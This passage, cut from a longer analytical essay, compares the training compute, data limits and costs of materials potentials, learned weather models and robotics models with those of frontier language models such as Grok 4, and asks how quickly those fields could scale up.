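For illustration, if the reference error is 40 meV per atom and the model error is 20, the total is about 45 when they are combined in quadrature. Cutting the model error tenfold would lower the total only to about 40, and would take over 300,000 times the compute at a scaling exponent of 0.18.

Hänseroth and Dreßler's simulations of molten alkali chlorides gave densities 11% to 18% too low. They trace part of this error to the PBE calculations in OMat24, which leave out dispersion, a weak attraction between atoms. GNoME had a smaller version of the problem. Only 84% of its stable crystals of two or three elements remained stable when its researchers rechecked them with r2SCAN.

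Potentials for materials are already close to accurate enough for some practical work. Wood and colleagues consider an error of 10 to 20 meV per atom good enough for practical work on crystals, and the medium UMA model has an error of 18 meV per atom on a standard test. Its error for carbon dioxide in porous materials is about three times their target, so a better model would still help there.

Developers could instead spend the compute on more accurate labels. Meta did this for molecules by using ωB97M-V, a functional that is more accurate than PBE but takes more compute. Accurate labels are much scarcer for materials. *MatCalc* (2026), a benchmarking tool, lists potentials trained on 100.8 million PBE structures but only 388,000 from r2SCAN, which is more accurate. Developers can get more out of a small, accurate dataset by first pretraining on less accurate labels, as they did for one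 of the r2SCAN potentials in *MatCalc*. Hänseroth and Dreßler estimate that a single material usually requires a few hundred to a few thousand extra calculations.

Producing a million labels with a method that needs a thousand times as much compute per label as OMol25's would take about 14 billion core-hours, or 5e23 FLOP. That is 24 times the compute used to pretrain UMA-L, but a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The financial costs are harder to compare because operations cost more on ordinary processors than on AI chips. Molecule size is also a constraint. The compute required for coupled cluster, a standard high-accuracy method, grows with roughly the seventh power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation about 128 times longer. A developer could get excellent labels for small molecules but would have to hope that the model generalizes to large ones.

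I find the reply convincing as an argument for more computation, but hardly any of that computation would count as training.

### From low energy to a usable material

More accurate energies do not always give better predictions of how a material behaves. UMA-L predicts which crystals are stable as well as the medium model does, but its error on thermal conductivity is more than three times as large (0.67 against 0.20, where zero is perfect). Conductivity depends on how the energy curves as atoms vibrate, and UMA-L predicts forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. *UniFFBench*, a 2025 comparison of potentials with experimental measurements, found that many simulations never finish, a problem that energy tests miss. The models differed fourfold in raw speed, but more than 53-fold after allowing for failed runs.

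Some evidence suggests that scale also improves useful predictions. The GNoME researchers used their potential to identify superionic conductors, solids that charged atoms move through easily and that could be used in batteries. On 623 unseen compositions, classification errors fell as a power law with the amount of training data. However, the researchers checked these predictions against DFT-based simulations, not experiments.

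Making the material is slower still. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME predicted that 380,000 of them were stable, meaning that they would not lower their energy by breaking up into other known compounds. The calculation doesn't show how to make a crystal, what it would cost or what it could be used for. Merchant and Cubuk note that a new stable crystal can take months of experimental work. At one month each, a single laboratory team would need about 32,000 years to make all 380,000. A more accurate potential could help the team considerably by shortening the list, but the team would still have to make the remaining crystals one by one.

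## Weather models

Forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right, while testing a predicted material can take months. They also have a long public record of past weather to train on. Even so, most leading weather models have used tens or hundreds of thousands of times less training compute than Grok 4. The main training set covers a few decades of global weather, and larger models have begun to overfit it.

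### How a learned forecast works

A weather model starts from the state of the atmosphere, written as numbers on a grid that covers the globe. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model whose grid points are 0.25 degrees apart, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. Each of the million or so points has 84 values, such as temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere, so one state contains 87 million numbers. GenCast takes the current state and the one from 12 hours earlier, and predicts the state 12 hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the current state and repeats the step, producing a 15-day forecast in 30 steps.

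GenCast produces each new state by refining random noise in 20 stages. Different noise leads to a different plausible forecast, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble. If 40 of 50 forecasts show a storm making landfall, the chance of landfall is about 80%. GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, makes a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error. When several outcomes are possible, their average gives the lowest squared error, so GraphCast's forecasts blur at long range.

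Traditional weather models solve physics equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. According to *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes to produce a 10-day forecast. GenCast makes a 15-day forecast in 8 minutes on one chip, although its grid is coarser.

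### One planet's history

Weather observations are too scattered to fill a grid, so ECMWF combines them with short forecasts from its physics model to reconstruct past weather everywhere, a process called reanalysis. Its ERA5 reanalysis gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1959, and nearly all global weather models train on it.

Values in the archive that are close in time or place are strongly correlated, so it contains much less independent information than its size suggests. For example, the temperature in Paris at noon is a good guide to the temperature there at one o'clock, and to the temperature in Versailles. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) used the hourly states from 1979 to 2016. That is about 333,000 states, each with 71 variables on a global grid, or 25 trillion numbers in total.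 If weather two weeks apart is effectively unrelated, those 38 years contain only about 1,000 independent stretches of global weather, though each includes many separate regional events.

The archive of past weather grows by only one year of data annually, and developers can't make new observations of earlier years. They can start their training data in 1959 instead of 1979, but the added decades have far fewer satellite observations.

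This record might support little training compute. Subramanian and colleagues' network turns each patch of 4 by 4 grid points into one token, so the years it was trained on contain 22 billion tokens. If weather data scaled like text, one compute-optimal pass would use about 1.4e20 FLOP, and four passes with a correspondingly larger model would use about 2e21. These figures are rough, because smaller patches would give more tokens without adding any weather data.

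### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

Google DeepMind trained GenCast on 32 TPUv5 chips, for three and a half days on a coarse grid and one and a half on the full one. That makes 3,840 chip-hours. The faster of the two TPUv5 versions can perform 4.59e14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran at 35% of that speed, the total is

(3,840 × 3,600 seconds) × (4.59 × 10^14 operations a second) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2e21 FLOP

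Grok 4's training compute of 5e26 FLOP is about 225,000 times GenCast's. If GenCast was trained on the slower version of the chip, its total would be 9.5e20 FLOP, and Grok 4's would be about 525,000 times as large.

GenCast's chips may well have run at less than 35% of their peak speed. Subramanian and colleagues counted GraphCast's operations directly and estimated that its training took about 1e21 FLOP, a fifth of it for fine-tuning on multi-step forecasts. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 TPUv4 chips, which could have performed 20 times as many operations at full speed. Its network passes messages between neighbouring points, and the chips spend much of their time moving data rather than calculating. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that on H100 chips, Microsoft's Aurora ran at 37% of peak speed, ECMWF's AIFS at 1.7% and GraphCast at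 1%.

The table uses chip times from *One2N* (2026), *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) and *Sonny-ENS* (2026). Where only chip time is public, the compute totals are based on an assumed 35% of peak speed, so they are probably upper limits.

| Model | Year | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 2023 | Operation count | about 1e21 | 500,000 |
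| GenCast | 2023 | 3,840 TPUv5-hours | up to 2.2e21 | at least 220,000 |
| NeuralGCM | 2023 | 129,000 TPUv4-hours | up to 4.5e22 | at least 11,000 |
| Aurora, pretraining only | 2024 | 13,400 A100-hours | up to 5.3e21 | at least 94,000 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2025 | 82,000 H100-hours and 7,700 A100-hours | up to 1.05e23 | at least 4,700 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 2026 | Training steps and network size | about 1e22 | 50,000 |
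| ASTRA | 2026 | 449 H200-hours | up to 5.6e20 | at least 890,000 |
| Sonny-ENS | 2026 | 65 A40-hours | up to 1.2e19 | at least 40 million |

The total for NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 could be far too high. Yu and colleagues tested SFNO, an earlier network that also relies on spherical transforms, and it reached only 9.6 trillion operations a second on an H100 even when loading data caused no delay. At that speed, FourCastNet 3's H100 time would come to about 3e21 FLOP. AIFS, which has 255 million parameters, ran at 34 trillion operations a second. Even a month of training on 64 H100s at that speed would use only about 6e21 FLOP.

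WeatherNext 3 is Google's newest global model. Its first two training stages took 500,000 steps, each with 64 examples and two sampled forecasts per example (Rasp, Babenko et al., *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). The core of the network has about 400 million parameters, judging by its width and depth, and works on a mesh of 41,000 points. Counting each mesh point as a token, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives 6e21 FLOP for those two stages, or a quarter of that if they used a coarser mesh, as GenCast's first stage did. Later stages on finer grids and a second copy of the model bring the estimated total to 1e22 FLOP, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

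Models built for supercomputers may be the exceptions. Subramanian and colleagues cite Oak Ridge National Laboratory's ORBIT models and Argonne National Laboratory's AERIS as evidence that weather models are reaching about 100 billion parameters. Training a model of that size for one pass through the same 22 billion tokens would take 1.3e22 FLOP. Fourteen passes would take 1.8e23 FLOP and reduce the gap to a factor of about 2,800. But parameter counts alone don't show that anyone has used this much compute, because a large model can be trained briefly.

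### Gains over physics models

Forecasters often judge an ensemble by its continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a single quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature in one place,

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

where y is what happened and x and x′ are the values in any two of the ensemble's forecasts. The first term penalises forecasts far from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that an ensemble can't score well by being confident and wrong. Lower scores are better.

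GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes GenCast as the first learned ensemble to clearly beat the top physics-based system at high resolution. A five-day training run on 32 chips was enough to outperform a system that scientists had spent decades improving, though GenCast still needs ECMWF's reanalysis for training and starting conditions.

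WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% for conditions above the surface. Rasp and colleagues equate this to six extra hours of forecast at the same accuracy. Forecasts have traditionally gained about one day per decade, so the improvement represents two and a half years of progress in little more than a year. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from compute, because the core of the new network has more than twice as many parameters, but the model also learned from 20 more years of reanalysis and from satellite images.

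*Sonny-ENS* separates some of these effects on a small scale. Using 21 million parameters instead of 69 million made its CRPS 5.2% worse. In a small non-ensemble version, replacing the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) with a more common one raised error by 3.3%. At this size, a better training method can improve forecasts nearly as much as tripling the number of parameters.

### Scaling studies and overfitting

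Yu and colleagues trained five kinds of weather model on ERA5 and fitted the loss as a power law of the number of examples processed. The exponents ranged from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora, so processing ten times as many examples cut Aurora's loss to less than a third. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error fell by a factor of about 1.8. They recommend spending a fixed budget on longer training rather than a larger model.

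These exponents are steeper than those for language, but they come from short runs that ended before the models had seen all the data once, so they can't show what happens when the data run out. Together, the study's experiments took more than 430,000 GPU-hours, over 100 times the chip-hours of GenCast's final training run.

Subramanian and colleagues tested scaling at much higher compute. They trained 15 sizes of a plain Transformer, with up to 457 million parameters, using 6e16 to 6e19 FLOP. Error fell steadily as compute increased, and the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.58. A model with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast after six hours of training on 32 A100 chips, using about 6e19 FLOP, or roughly a seventeenth of GraphCast's total.

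The fitted trend was then used to plan two larger runs. The first trained a 385-million-parameter model with 3e20 FLOP, over about six passes through the data. The second trained a 1.24-billion-parameter model with 2.25e21 FLOP, over 14 passes. In both runs, the error levelled off before reaching the predicted value. The larger model's error on unseen weather increasingly exceeded its error on the training data, which points to overfitting. Stronger regularization (methods that discourage memorising) narrowed this gap but did not reduce the error to the predicted level.

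This is the clearest evidence for the limits explanation in any of the scientific fields, and the problems begin at about the scale expected from the text rule. Extending the fit to 5e26 FLOP would require a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and about 2,800 passes through the same 38 years of data. But the evidence comes from one architecture, which makes a single forecast rather than an ensemble. The studies of repeated text also found that careful tuning can make many more passes useful, and nobody has tested this as thoroughly for weather models.

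In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) used the same family of models to make forecasts of up to ten days. More compute reduced error most at six hours, and the benefit shrank as the forecasts got longer. Humidity and some winds departed from the overall trend after about a week. A developer who looks only at the six-hour error would overestimate how much a larger training run improves forecasts a week ahead.

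WeatherNext 3 may show a milder form of overfitting. It predicted the tracks and strength of tropical cyclones slightly better than WeatherNext 2, but the cyclones in its ensemble forecasts varied too little in strength and size. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network overfitted the cyclone records, which contain far fewer examples than the gridded data.

### Chaos and the two-week horizon

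The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states develop into different weather. While an error is small, it grows roughly as

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/τ)

where e₀ is the error at the start, t the time since then and τ the time the error takes to double. Suppose τ is two days. Halving the initial error then makes the forecast useful for two more days, and cutting it to a tenth adds less than seven.

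In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones and soon spread to them, so each improvement in detail extends the range of useful forecasts by less than the last. In one standard description of turbulence, each halving of the size of the smallest observed features adds only 63% as much time as the previous halving. If the first halving added one day, infinitely many halvings would add only 2.7 days in total.

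*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) explains that the usual forecast limit of about two weeks applies to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway through the atmosphere by mass. Other quantities have different limits. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) argues for a much longer limit. If that is right, forecasts have more room to improve, but forecasters would need a very accurate starting state to achieve those gains. More training compute can reduce the errors a model adds at each step, but it can't replace missing measurements of the atmosphere's starting state.

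### Finer grids, ensembles and raw observations

A finer grid is the most obvious use for more compute. Going from 0.25 to 0.1 degrees gives 6.25 times as many points and represents storms, coasts and mountains in more detail. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, a regional model for the United States with a 3-kilometre grid. Its developers trained it on nine years of data for about a month and a half on eight H100s, using at most 1.1e22 FLOP. Its grid covers about a thirtieth of the Earth's surface, so training a global version in the same way would take up to 3e23 FLOP, about 1,500 times less than a frontier language model.

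A global weather model at 3-kilometre resolution would need a global record that fine, and ERA5's native grid is about ten times coarser. Finer data also tend to cover fewer years. WeatherNext 3's 0.1-degree outputs were trained only on ECMWF data from 2016 onwards, because ERA5 doesn't have that resolution. Developers can avoid training a fine model from scratch by building on a coarser one. *One2N* reaches 0.07 degrees by adding correction modules to a coarser model and keeping that model's parameters frozen.

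Enlarging an ensemble mostly adds to the compute used after training. A thousand GenCast forecasts would take about 133 chip-hours, which is little compute for a weather agency. Some developers do train several copies of a model so that the differences between them reflect uncertainty, as with the 29 copies in SFNO-BVMC. But Google went from four copies in WeatherNext 2 to two in WeatherNext 3, and using one model instead of three made *Sonny-ENS* only 0.8% worse.

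Weather models can improve further by using raw observations. A model trained only on reanalysis also learns the mistakes of the physics model used to produce it, and ERA5 has known biases in rainfall and surface temperature. A forecast that starts from ECMWF's operational analysis also relies on information that is 6 to 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 adds satellite images no more than about an hour old and trains directly on weather station data. At short range, this reduced its temperature error (measured by CRPS) at stations not used in training by up to 30% compared with WeatherNext 2. Issuing forecasts every hour instead of every six hours added two to three hours of useful warning for rain.

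ECMWF is going further with AI-DOP, which predicts future observations directly from past ones. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) announced in November that the system was moving to real-time forecasts without physics-based analysis. Observations could support larger training runs than ERA5 alone, since one hourly satellite mosaic in WeatherNext 3 has 71 million values, about as many as a whole ERA5 state in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments. However, the satellite images show the same weather that ERA5 already describes, and the ones Google used go back only to 2016. Physics models could supply new weather by simulating additional years, as quantum-mechanical calculations supply new structures for interatomic potentials. But a weather model trained on those simulations would again learn the simulator's errors.

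## What is spent on training, data and machines

GenCast trained for 3,840 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,000 at October 2026 H100 rental prices. Training Grok 4 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most robotics and science models are much closer in training cost to GenCast than to Grok 4, so a moderately sized company or public programme could pay for a far larger training run. The data and experiments often cost more than the training run itself.

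### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu convert training compute into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (useful FLOP per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 running at 35% of its peak speed performs about 3.5e14 useful FLOP a second. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At that speed and $2.74 an hour, 1e24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million.

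The table applies this price to the main training runs discussed so far. For UMA-L, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast, it uses the developers' chip time instead of the FLOP total, because these networks use chips less efficiently. For GEN-1.5, it uses the earlier guess of 100 to 1,000 chips for eight months.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost of a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | $1.1 billion | – |
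| Robot manipulation trend line, August 2025 | 2.3e24 | $5 million | $510 million |
| GEN-1.5 | 7e23 to 7e24 | $1.6 million to $16 million | $160 million to $1.6 billion |
| GR00T-N1.5, robot training only | 1e23 | $220,000 | $22 million |
| Evo 2 | 2.2e24 | $4.8 million | $480 million |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37e23 | $520,000 | $52 million |
| UMA-L | 2.1e22 | $210,000 | $21 million |
| FourCastNet 3 | up to 1.05e23 | $230,000 | $23 million |
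| GenCast | up to 2.2e21 | $11,000 | $1.1 million |

These are replacement costs at recent prices, and the developers may have paid much less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, less than half the figure in the table. It assumed about $2 per chip-hour and fewer chip-hours than the table does, which implies that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak. It got the same total when it calculated the cost from chip depreciation and the price of power. Electricity was only $25 million to $62 million of this, for 310 gigawatt-hours at an assumed 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

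Lower-precision arithmetic can also reduce the cost. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, the largest models of 2026 might use about 1e27 FLOP, since 200,000 H100s could perform 1.3e27 operations in three months using 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed. At $2.74 per H100 an hour, that would cost about $1.2 billion, only slightly more than the table gives for Grok 4.

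One-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that prices fell to a low of about $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Newer chips don't necessarily make training cheaper for a small customer. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. NVIDIA reached 520 trillion operations a second per chip with Cosmos 3 on similar hardware. At that speed and price, 1e24 FLOP would cost $5.1 million, more than twice as much as on H100s. However, SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour for April, and at that price training would cost about the same on either chip. The sources measure prices differently, so the increase since April may be smaller than it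 looks.

Over a longer period, the cost per operation has fallen. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the inflation-adjusted price of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Compute grew more, by a factor of about 24 between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

### Experiments, failed runs and staff

The cost of a final run leaves out most of what a company spends to produce a model. Epoch AI used press reports and its own assumptions to estimate that OpenAI spent about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final runs. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024 and $5 billion in total. The reports were based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024,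 so the figures for the last months of the year were projections.

The cost of the final runs is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the low values gives $130 million, and combining the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but final runs could plausibly have taken 5% or 20% of the budget instead of 10%, which would still mean that most of it was spent on other things.

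Denain and Wu used the two Chinese companies in their study to test whether companies trailing the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and devoted a larger share of it to final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai spent $216 million, and its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost an estimated $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%.

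Robot and science laboratories haven't published comparable accounts. The limited evidence suggests that final runs may take an even smaller share of their compute. Yu and colleagues' scaling experiments with weather models would cost about $1.2 million at the October price, compared with $11,000 for training GenCast. When a full-size run is that cheap, researchers can afford to repeat it many times with different settings. Generalist's experiments are harder to separate from its final run, because the company changed GEN-1.5's architecture and algorithms during training.

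Staff account for a larger share of spending when training runs are small. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute makes up 57% to 70% of total spending, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. The total is unaudited; Epoch AI derived it from Anthropic's projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss. By comparison, a hypothetical robotics company with 100 researchers and engineers, each paid $400,000 a year, would spend $40 million a year on their pay, enough to repeat GR00T-N1.5's robot training about 180 times. Such a company would be unlikely to choose a small training run just to save money on chips.

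### Compute outside the frontier laboratories

The world has enough AI chips for larger robot and science models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational capacity, and the five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half.

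Epoch AI has since published separate estimates for the five, and the medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of 16 million. If installation takes six months instead, about 12 million chips were running and the share rises to 51%, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

With the shorter delay, nearly 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside these laboratories. At 35% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 40 hours. But these chips were already in use for other work. Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its users, and about half of Google's computing capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI also lists smaller language-model companies, image and sound generation, biology and robotics as likely users, but does not estimate how much each uses.

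A smaller company has to rent GPUs in a tight market. By March 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out, and SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s. Half the providers it asked had none left. A training run of 1e25 FLOP, 100 times the compute used for GR00T-N1.5's robot training, would need about 3,700 H100s for three months.

Contract terms can raise the cost further, because most large providers prefer to rent chips for at least a year. At the March price of $2.35, renting 3,700 H100s for a year would cost $76 million, although the run would use only about $22 million worth of chip time at October prices. SemiAnalysis's contract prices assume that the customer pays a quarter in advance, which would be $19 million. The company could use the remaining nine months for experiments, as OpenAI does with most of its research compute, but it would have to be confident that it had enough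 useful experiments to run.

Competition for chips is likely to get harder. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing capacity each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at these rates, Epoch AI calculates that they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. It doubts that such growth can continue without an economic transformation, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. For now, the two companies can outbid almost anyone. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $110 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the cost of GR00T-N1.5's robot training in about three minutes.

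### What robotics companies have raised

Investors have put large sums into robotics companies, most of which have little revenue. Physical Intelligence is in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Investors valued the company at $11.5 billion earlier in the year.

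| Company | Latest round or valuation | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | In talks for at least $1 billion at about $20 billion, October 2026 | Robot models |
| Skild AI | $14 billion valuation, January 2026 | Robot models |
| Generalist | $400 million at $2 billion, June 2026 | Robot models |
| Standard Bots | $200 million at $1 billion, June 2026 | Robot arms |
| Humanoid | $152 million at $1.35 billion, July 2026 | Humanoid robots |

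*Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) covers Generalist's funding round, in which NVIDIA took part. The last two entries are from *Standard Bots hits $1bn valuation in $200M robotics raise* (Dina, 2026) and *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A company buys chips with the money it raises, not with its valuation. If Generalist spent all of its $400 million round on H100 time at the October price, it could buy 1.8e26 FLOP, about a third of the total used to train Grok 4. Spending a tenth of the round is more realistic and would buy 1.8e25 FLOP, 180 times the compute used for GR00T-N1.5's robot training.

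How much of a funding round a company can spend on compute depends on its business. Standard Bots plans to use its money to expand a factory on Long Island. Physical Intelligence sells no robots and in October opened its models to outside developers, who fine-tune them and run them on their own machines. That leaves more of its money for research. Generalist buys standard robot arms, but Sacra's company profile *Generalist* describes expensive data collection around the world and a staff of engineers and technicians who set up robots for customers.

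Companies also tend to spend more on training models that are commercially important, as Denain and Wu observe. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and its estimated $18 million training cost was about 80 times what GR00T-N1.5's robot training would cost now. Skild reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million in September 2026, but Physical Intelligence had none, according to Bloomberg's sources. Until a company's robot models earn money, it has to fund larger training runs with investors' money, which also has to cover its other costs.

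### What an hour of robot data costs

Robotics companies seldom disclose what they pay for recordings, but Generalist's fundraising sets an upper limit on what it paid. The company had more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026, and Sacra estimates that it had raised about $140 million before its June round. If it had spent all of that money on recordings, they would have cost at most $280 an hour. The true figure must be much lower, because the company also had to pay for chips and staff.

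Wages give a rough idea of how much lower the cost could be. If an hour of recording from a person wearing a device costs $20, including the device and checking the data, half a million hours would cost $10 million. Teleoperation costs more because it also occupies a robot and produces more unusable recordings. If each hour costs $20 for the operator and $5 for wear on the robot, and half the recordings are discarded, each useful hour costs $50 and half a million useful hours cost $25 million. These rates are illustrative, and wages vary greatly between countries.

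At those rates, Generalist's recordings would have cost about as much as the highest estimate for training GEN-1.5 and several times the lowest. They would cost only 1% to 2% as much as a training run the size of Grok 4's at October prices.

Compute takes a larger share of spending as a company collects more recordings, because the cost of recordings rises in proportion to their length, while the compute they can use rises with the square of their length. At $20 an hour and 1,000 tokens a second, recordings cost more than a single compute-optimal pass until the collection reaches about 2.3 million hours. A run of 5e26 FLOP would need 11 million hours, which would cost about $220 million to record and $1.1 billion to train on. At 100 tokens a second, the same run would need 113 million hours, which would cost about $2.3 billion to record, twice as much as the chips. Four passes through the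 data would cut these recording costs to a quarter.

A company that adapts a pretrained model may spend more on training than on data. NVIDIA's 500 hours of recordings for DreamZero would cost $25,000 at the assumed teleoperation rate. Training on them for nearly 50 passes took an estimated 21,000 B200-hours, worth $77,000 at SemiAnalysis's April price and $200,000 at the November price.

### Computing and experiments in science

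Organisations that apply AI to science also have to pay for laboratory work. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, has to test its drug candidates, eventually in patients. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, which combine AI with automated experiments, need instruments, robots and materials. But a fairly small share of a large science budget would buy a lot of training. If Biohub spent a tenth of the $500 million for its Virtual Biology Initiative on H100 time, it could train a model with almost 100 times ESMC's compute. The remaining $450 million could pay for measurements of protein structure and function that the model would otherwise lack.

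For materials models, computing can be expensive even when little of it is used for training, because the training data must also be computed. OMol25 took at least 2 billion core-hours, which would cost at least $40 million at an assumed 2 cents per core-hour on an ordinary processor. That is about 190 times the cost of UMA-L's pretraining. By Wood and colleagues' scaling law, a run 100 times larger than UMA-L's would need about six times as many structures. At OMol25's average of 14 core-hours each, the additional 2.3 billion structures would cost about $640 million, compared with $21 million for the training run. The total would be lower for many crystals, which take less computation than OMol25's molecules, but labeling the structures would probably still cost more than training.

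Public programmes can provide machine time instead of cash. The US Genesis Mission, for example, draws on the Department of Energy's supercomputers and laboratories. A month on the LineShine supercomputer, at the speed Zhou and colleagues reached, would provide 3.1e24 FLOP, which would cost nearly $7 million on rented H100s.

### Which budgets could pay for a run 100 times larger

A run with 100 times as much robot training as GR00T-N1.5 would cost about $22 million. Physical Intelligence could easily afford this if it completes its planned round, and Generalist would need 6% of its $400 million round. If experiments cost nine times as much as the final run, as they did at OpenAI, the total would be $220 million, or more than half of Generalist's round. Humanoid could pay for the run alone but not for that many experiments.

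Generalist would find it much harder to increase its own training compute 100-fold. GEN-1.5 may have used $1.6 million to $16 million of chip time, so a run with 100 times as much would cost $160 million to $1.6 billion. It would also need ten times as much data, and another 4.5 million hours at $20 an hour would cost $90 million. The company could barely afford the cheapest version and would need to raise more money for anything more expensive.

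In biology, training a model with 100 times ESMC's compute would cost a tenth of the initiative's $500 million, and 100 times Evo 2's compute would cost nearly all of it. A weather agency could probably afford the $1.1 million needed to train a model with 100 times GenCast's compute, but existing models overfit, which suggests that the agency should improve the data first. In materials, the chip time for 100 times UMA-L's compute would cost $21 million, but the new calculations would cost another $640 million, more than Generalist has raised in total.

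The largest AI companies could pay for any of these runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 30 times the highest cost estimate for a training run 100 times as large as GEN-1.5's. A lack of money can't explain why companies of that size have not trained much larger robot or science models.

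## How quickly a field could close the gap if it tried

A large AI company that decided to train a robot or protein model with 100 times more compute could probably have the chips running within months. Whether the field would advance as quickly is much less certain. People who expect a sudden advance usually point to a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the original version, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. For robot and science models, the argument is about training, and it requires that the chips exist, someone would pay to use them, current methods can use them, and the resulting models would perform better. If all four conditions hold, a field can catch up about as fast as companies can rent chips.

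People made the same argument about language models. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay written in 2020 soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, put the cost of GPT-3's training compute at $5 million and argued that the largest technology companies could easily afford 100 times more. It predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects of that size within months. It judged that there was plenty of text to train on, but warned that several such projects at once could use up NVIDIA's supply of chips. Even with abundant data and rich companies, the increase took three and a half years: the first model in Epoch AI's list with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023.

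### Chips and buyers

Enough chips exist, and their owners can reassign them quickly. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2. At 35% of peak speed, Colossus 1 could supply 1e25 FLOP, 100 times the compute used for GR00T-N1.5's robot training, in a little over a day. New chips are also being installed faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install hardware in early 2025 but weeks by the end of the year.

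The supply of AI chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips alone could repeat Grok 4's training in under nine days.

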